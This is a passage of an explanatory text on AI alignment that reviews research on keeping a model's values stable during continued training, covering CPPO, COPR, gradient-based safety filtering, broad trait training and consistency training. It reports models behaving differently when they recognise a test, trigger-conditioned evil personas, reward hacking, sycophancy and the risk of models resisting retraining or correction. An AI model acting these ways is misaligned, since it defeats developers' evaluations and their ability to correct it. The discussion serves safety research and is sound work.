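All of these methods work best on goals that somebody has thought of. Khanzadeh and colleagues' guarantee, for example, holds only if the truth is among the original candidates. When they examined networks that bypassed an internal step that every candidate relied on, some certificates were wrong and the procedure didn't reveal it. Twenty extra random tests exposed 69% of these false certificates but missed the rest. Developers should therefore set aside some tests that don't target any particular goal, without relying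 on them to catch every error.

The number of tests also limits what a clean result can establish. If an agent makes the right choice in all 200 conflict cases, its true failure rate could be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would fail in 15,000 of a million similar cases in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a method that extrapolates from the most worrying responses in a small sample to estimate risks at up to a thousand times as many queries. Such estimates help with rare failures, but they assume the sample resembles the queries the system will receive in use.

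That assumption fails if a model recognises a test and behaves differently in it. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a system that directs its own exploration might change course once it realises it is in a sandbox. Evidence from models with conditional behaviour makes this a serious concern. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a model to adopt an evil persona only when a trigger was present. Without the trigger, they didn't see the rise along the persona vector that accompanied successful attacks on the model's safeguards, so an internal monitor run only on trigger-free tests could also have missed the persona.

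Those researchers built the switch deliberately, but Dubiński and colleagues' models became sensitive to context without a designed trigger, misbehaving mainly when prompts resembled the harmful part of their training data. Neither study shows a model hiding a goal from its evaluators, but both show that a model can behave well in one recognisable setting and badly in another. Because a test can be such a setting, a model that behaves well in it may still behave badly elsewhere.

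Comparisons over time could also be misleading if further training makes a model better at recognizing tests, because its results could improve while its conduct in use gets worse. Developers can look for this by comparing test results with the model's behavior in real conflicts from the system's logs, and by running internal monitors during ordinary use, when any trigger is more likely to be present.

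## Training methods that try to preserve values

A conflict test can only reveal that a goal has changed. To prevent the change, developers could save the objective in a separate model that scores behaviour, and keep using those scores to train the system as it learns new tasks.

### Saving the objective as a reward model

Many language models already come with something like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model, here called the policy, to write answers that score highly. Before teaching it something new, they could freeze the old reward model $r_{old}$ and add its score to the new objective:

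$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{new task}}\big[r_{new}(x,y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[r_{old}(x,y)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the policy's answer to prompt $x$, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the old objective, and $Q$ is any set of prompts the developers choose.

Replay needs a correct answer for every stored input, but a reward model can score answers to unlabelled prompts, so $Q$ can include conflict tests. The policy can also learn better answers than its old ones. Because the reward model is separate from the policy, developers can check it before using it. In the coin-and-exit example, they could use it to score both directions when the coin is on the left and the exit is on the right.

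The choice of $Q$ still matters. A saved reward for reaching the coin does not favour going to the coin over going to the exit on old levels, where the coin is always at the exit, or on new levels, where there is no coin. It would keep the learner going to the coin only if training included levels where the coin and the exit are in different places. *Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Reward Model Rehearsal* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies a related idea to agents whose reward functions change between stages of learning.

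Like any frozen part of a network, a frozen reward model can still fail if its inputs change. Suppose developers save memory by building it as a small frozen layer on top of the policy's own network. The layer takes one feature, which is 1 for honest answers, and subtracts another, which is 1 for flattering ones, so an honest answer scores 1 and a flattering answer scores −1. If later training swapped what the two features represent, the scores would swap too, even though the layer had not changed. A complete swap is unlikely, but a partial shift would also distort the scores. Developers can avoid this by saving a full copy of the network that supplies the reward model's inputs.

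Even a full copy may be wrong about new situations, because a reward model is a trained network and can learn a proxy. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *CPPO*, trained one on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts about relationships. In 74.4% of test pairs of the same kind, it picked the summary that people preferred. Some of the errors probably reflect disagreement between people, but the saved objective was far from exact even on familiar material. Training a policy on the reward model's scores also amplifies such errors. If the reward model badly overrates one kind of answer that the policy gives once in 1,000 attempts, training will make that answer more common. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues judged their policies with a second, larger reward model.

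The policy may also fail to learn the objective that the reward model scores. The CoinRun agent learnt to run to the right even though its reward was correct, so preserving that reward perfectly would not have helped.

### Preference training that retains old answers

A frozen reward model can't learn new preferences, and people's preferences change. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when government policies and public opinion shifted several times. But a reward model that keeps learning can also forget. After further training on Reddit posts about other topics, the model's accuracy on relationship posts fell from 74.4% to 69.7%. With a penalty that protected important weights, it fell to 72.0%.

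Continual alignment methods therefore update the policy and the reward while trying to keep what earlier preference training achieved. Continual proximal policy optimization (CPPO) does this by treating each answer differently. If $x$ is a prompt together with an answer, the method maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha(x)\,L_{learn}(x)-\beta(x)\big(\log P_\theta(x)-\log P_{old}(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

minus a term for errors in predicting reward. $L_{learn}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning objective, and the squared term penalises changes in how likely the policy is to give that answer. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on how likely the answer is and how well it scores:

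| Probability of the answer | Reward | Weight on learning, $\alpha$ | Weight on retention, $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Raised | Raised |
| High | Low | Raised | Lowered |
| Low | High | Raised | Lowered |
| Low | Low | Lowered | Lowered |

CPPO most strongly preserves answers that the policy already gives often and that score well. The current reward model assigns the scores, so if that model has drifted, CPPO will preserve answers that the drifted model scores highly.

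The second larger model gave human-written summaries a score of 2.90. After training on both groups of posts, the policy scored 3.21 with CPPO, 2.80 with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and 2.61 with standard reinforcement learning. The CPPO policy's score on relationship posts rose during the second stage. The experiment tested only summaries and included no safety questions. In Zhang and colleagues' derivation, the retention term applies to prompts from the previous task, but they assume that developers no longer have the old data, so in practice the term covers answers to current prompts.

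Continual optimal policy regularization (COPR), by some of the same researchers, keeps a sample of old prompts. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *COPR*, start from a known result about the best policy for a reward $r$ when a penalty keeps the policy close to its previous version:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{old}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

The number $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the old policy. Suppose the old policy gave two answers equally often, and the preferred answer earns a reward higher by $1.1\,\tau$. The best policy then gives the preferred answer about three times as often as the other, so their shares are about 75% and 25%. COPR stores such shares for each remembered prompt. During later training, it requires the policy's average distance from the stored shares not to exceed its value at the start of the new task, and it keeps increasing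 a penalty while the policy is over this limit.

An earlier version, *COPR* (2024), measured that distance with a KL divergence. The published version uses squared differences between log probabilities, because the KL divergence gives little weight to good answers that currently have low probability under the policy.

The stored shares measure only how likely the listed answers are relative to one another. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 60% of the time, complies 20% of the time and does something else the other 20%. If refusals fell to 6% and compliance to 2%, the ratio would still be three to one and COPR's constraint would still hold, but the model would now do something else 92% of the time. The researchers recognise that probabilities can fall this way and add ordinary training on the best answer to counteract it.

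COPR's three test tasks were answering questions, summarising posts and writing film reviews. The question-answering data include preferences for harmless answers, so the constraint can cover safety, but only on the stored prompts. The COPR paper reports that the method did about as well as retraining on all the preference data.

### A constraint on safety

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, define a broader constraint. For a model with weights $\theta$, let $S(\theta)$ be its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Training on a new task should keep the weights inside a "safety basin":

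$$\mathcal{B}=\{\theta: S(\theta)\le S_{max},\ \theta \text{ connected to } \theta_{aligned}\}$$

The attack success rate must stay below a limit, and the new weights must be in the same connected region as the original safe model's weights. The researchers measure the size of this region by shifting the weights in 100 random directions and averaging how safe the model remains. This tests how easily further changes would make a model unsafe, which its current answers may not reveal. The test covers only one set of harmful requests.

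Repeating the measurement throughout training would take too much computation, so Bach and colleagues filter the training data instead of enforcing the constraint. For each example, they compute the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the example would change the weights. They discard examples with unusually high or low loss, then train on the 20% of each batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median. The examples with large gradients were often questions with very short answers, whereas the model usually gives long ones.

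Three models were fine-tuned on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over the four stages.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
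| Selection by gradient | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The rates varied a lot from stage to stage, but gradient-based selection had the lowest average rate for every model. Random selection also helped, so part of the benefit may come from training on less data. On a second, more varied set of attacks, Llama's rate was 27.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, 31.0% with EWC and 5.0% with gradient-based selection.

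The Qwen2.5 results also show that a retention score is a poor measure of safety. Backward transfer was nearly the same with ordinary fine-tuning (−1.7 points) and selection by gradient (−1.8 points), but the attack success rate was more than three times as high with ordinary fine-tuning.

The three methods constrain different things during training:

| Method | What training constrains | On which inputs |
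|---|---|---|
| CPPO | How likely the policy is to give certain answers, especially those with high rewards | Current prompts |
| COPR | The relative probabilities of ranked answers | Remembered prompts from old preference tasks |
| Selection by gradient | Which examples the model learns from | New-task data, with no safety examples |

Selection by gradient may protect more than refusals, since it doesn't target any particular behaviour. TruthfulQA scores were also 3 to 4 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. But without a specific target, the method can't guarantee that any particular value will be preserved.

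### Training broad traits

Developers might not need to constrain every later update if the values they train are broad and robust enough to survive those updates. The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026), which tested whether good conduct can spread from limited training, as misconduct does in emergent misalignment.

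One experiment trained a model on generated conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and corrigibility, in 12 areas, such as medicine, law and engineering. One conversation might require correcting an unsupported medical claim, and another might require installing a risky software update in stages. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer, which determined the reward. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement-learning data, and the rest was standard. A baseline model received the same amount of training on standard data alone.

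The researchers then ran 53 evaluations from outside the trait dataset, covering deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, with a mean gain of 9.1 percentage points over all 53. After correction for multiple comparisons, it was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3. Its scores on science, mathematics and programming tests did not fall.

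In another run, the trait conversations were all about health. That model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, by 11.3 points on average. On programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400, which a habit of giving careful medical advice would not explain. The conversations alone don't explain the effect either. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, they found no significant gain on any of ten representative evaluations. Rewarding the traits produced significant gains on seven of the ten.

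They also tested whether the traits would survive harmful training, by fine-tuning models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
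| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models got worse at medicine, as intended, but the trait-trained model declined much less in other areas. Its scores on the three broader evaluations fell by an average of 0.26 less than the other model's. This is close to the test needed for objective drift, since the evaluations measure conduct in areas that the new training didn't cover.

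However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trait training, because the other model had received no reinforcement learning rather than the same amount of standard reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a lot of reinforcement learning of any kind might make a model harder to change. A separate test with prompts did use a baseline with the same amount of standard reinforcement learning. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to be careful and helpful raised both models' scores by about the same amount.

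More frequent refusals explain part of the gains. On the alignment evaluations, the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. When neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.11 on average. But the two models scored almost the same on two of the evaluations most relevant to hidden goals, with scores of 0.551 and 0.549 on a test for scheming, and 0.610 and 0.613 on a test for deception in the model's written reasoning.

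The model might also behave better because it recognises when it is being tested. To check this, the researchers looked at 16 evaluations built from real user data. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but the mean gain was 3.6 points, smaller than the gain across all 53 evaluations. Artificial tests are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though they may explain some of it.

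These results are good evidence for a broad disposition. Many of the evaluations test good conduct against some conflicting narrow habit, and the trait-trained model usually did better on them. But the evaluations can't distinguish a model that aims to benefit people from one that aims to give answers that a grader looking for benefit would reward, because those aims conflict only when an answer does harm that the grader can't see. The study also measured persistence after only one kind of harmful fine-tuning. The trait conversations were mixed into the standard training throughout, so the study doesn't show whether the traits would survive a long later stage without those conversations. In OpenAI's work on midtraining, most of the effect of documents about well-behaved AI systems disappeared during such a stage.

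### When the preserved goal is wrong

A method that protects a learner's goal makes a wrong goal harder to correct. Suppose the coin-and-exit learner starts with a weight of 0.1 on the coin and 0.9 on the exit, but its designers wanted it to pursue the coin. It makes no mistakes on old levels. The designers then discover the problem and train it on levels with the coin on the left and the exit on the right, where the target score is −1.

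With the diagonal EWC penalty of strength $\lambda$, training raises the coin's weight and lowers the exit's by the same amount:

$$d=\frac{1.8}{2+\lambda}$$

The learner's score on these levels starts at 0.8 and ends at $0.8-2d$. With $\lambda=1$, the final score is −0.4, so the learner now goes to the coin. With $\lambda=10$, the final score is +0.5, and the learner keeps going to the exit however long the designers train it. The correction succeeds only if $\lambda$ is below 2.5.

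The diagonal penalty was the only protection that kept the earlier learner going to the coin, but for the same reason it can now block a repair. In this example, any strength between 0.125 and 2.5 would have preserved the coin goal during training on levels without a coin and would still allow this correction, because training on levels where the goals conflict pushes much harder on the difference between the two weights. Nobody knows whether large networks have such a range, or how a developer would find it.

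Selection by gradient could have a similar drawback. An example that corrects a wrong goal contains an answer very different from the one the model would give, so it will often have a high loss and a large gradient, and Bach and colleagues' filter would tend to discard it. Developers could exempt corrective examples from the filter, but they would first have to know that the model needed correcting.

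*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) shows that a method meant to make models more reliable can strengthen a model's bad behavior. Consistency training teaches a model, usually on its own outputs, to give similar answers to related prompts or across different ways of answering the same prompt. Africa and Mani applied seven such methods to 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave in one of four ways.

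The researchers produced the sycophantic models by training them on examples that fitted two different rules, much as in CoinRun. In each example, a user correctly proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The model could therefore learn either "confirm correct answers" or "agree with the user". The researchers then tested the models with wrong answers and used those that had learnt to agree.

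| Misbehaviour | Share of runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Reliance on misleading cues in restaurant reviews | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

These figures combine all seven methods. The method that matches the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts had especially large effects, lowering reward hacking by 55 points on average and raising sycophancy by 19.

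Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses unstable behaviour and strengthens stable behaviour. The sycophantic models nearly always validated and praised the user, while the reward-hacking models used many different tricks. Training models on their own most likely answers, without choosing between answers or revising them, did not increase sycophancy, so choosing and revising answers seem to have contributed to the increase seen with consistency training.

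The danger depends on the starting model. Across the Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in versions without instruction training and had almost no effect in versions with it. The study didn't test scheming, but Africa and Mani think consistency training might reinforce it because they expect scheming to be a coherent, goal-directed failure. Reductions in one kind of misconduct could also hide increases in another. Scores for complying with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on average, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

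### Keeping a goal open to correction

An agent's decisions may need to change even when its goal stays the same. For example, developers want a refund agent to keep following the company's policy while it learns to handle deliveries, and to follow the new policy if the company changes it. A method that preserved the agent's old refund decisions would keep it following the original policy but would prevent it from adopting the new one.

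Chen and colleagues make a related distinction between alignment forgetting, in which good conduct deteriorates, and alignment conflict, in which two current norms are incompatible. They find that most methods deal only with forgetting. COPR, for example, pulls the model towards the best policy for past preferences, whether or not people still hold them. CPPO is more flexible because it weakens retention for answers that the current reward model scores badly, but it depends on that reward model being right. Chen and colleagues suggest encoding safety constraints in frozen layers and updating preferences about helpfulness in adapters, so that developers can treat the two differently. However, freezing weights doesn't guarantee that their effect on the model's behaviour will stay the same.

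Another option is to make openness to correction one of the preserved values. Jagadeesh and colleagues define corrigibility to include accepting correction or shutdown and not guarding one's goals. Trait training raised their model's corrigibility score from 0.264 to 0.468, which still leaves a lot of room for failure. The score also comes from conversations, and a model could accept correction in conversation but change very little when developers retrain it.

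Resistance to retraining is useful against an attacker but harmful when developers are fixing their own mistake, and it affects both because a weight update doesn't identify who ordered it. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that better methods for entrenching good personas could also lock in bad ones. They showed that helpful instructions could still steer the trait-trained model, but this doesn't show that it can be retrained, because instructions don't change its weights.

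To test whether a model's values are both stable and correctable, developers could train one copy of the model on an unrelated task and another on examples meant to revise a value. The first copy should make the same choices in conflict tests as before, and the second should adopt the revised value. Developers could also count how many examples the revision takes. If a protective method raised that number from 100 to 10,000, the goal would be more stable, but correcting a mistake in it would also take 100 times as many examples.
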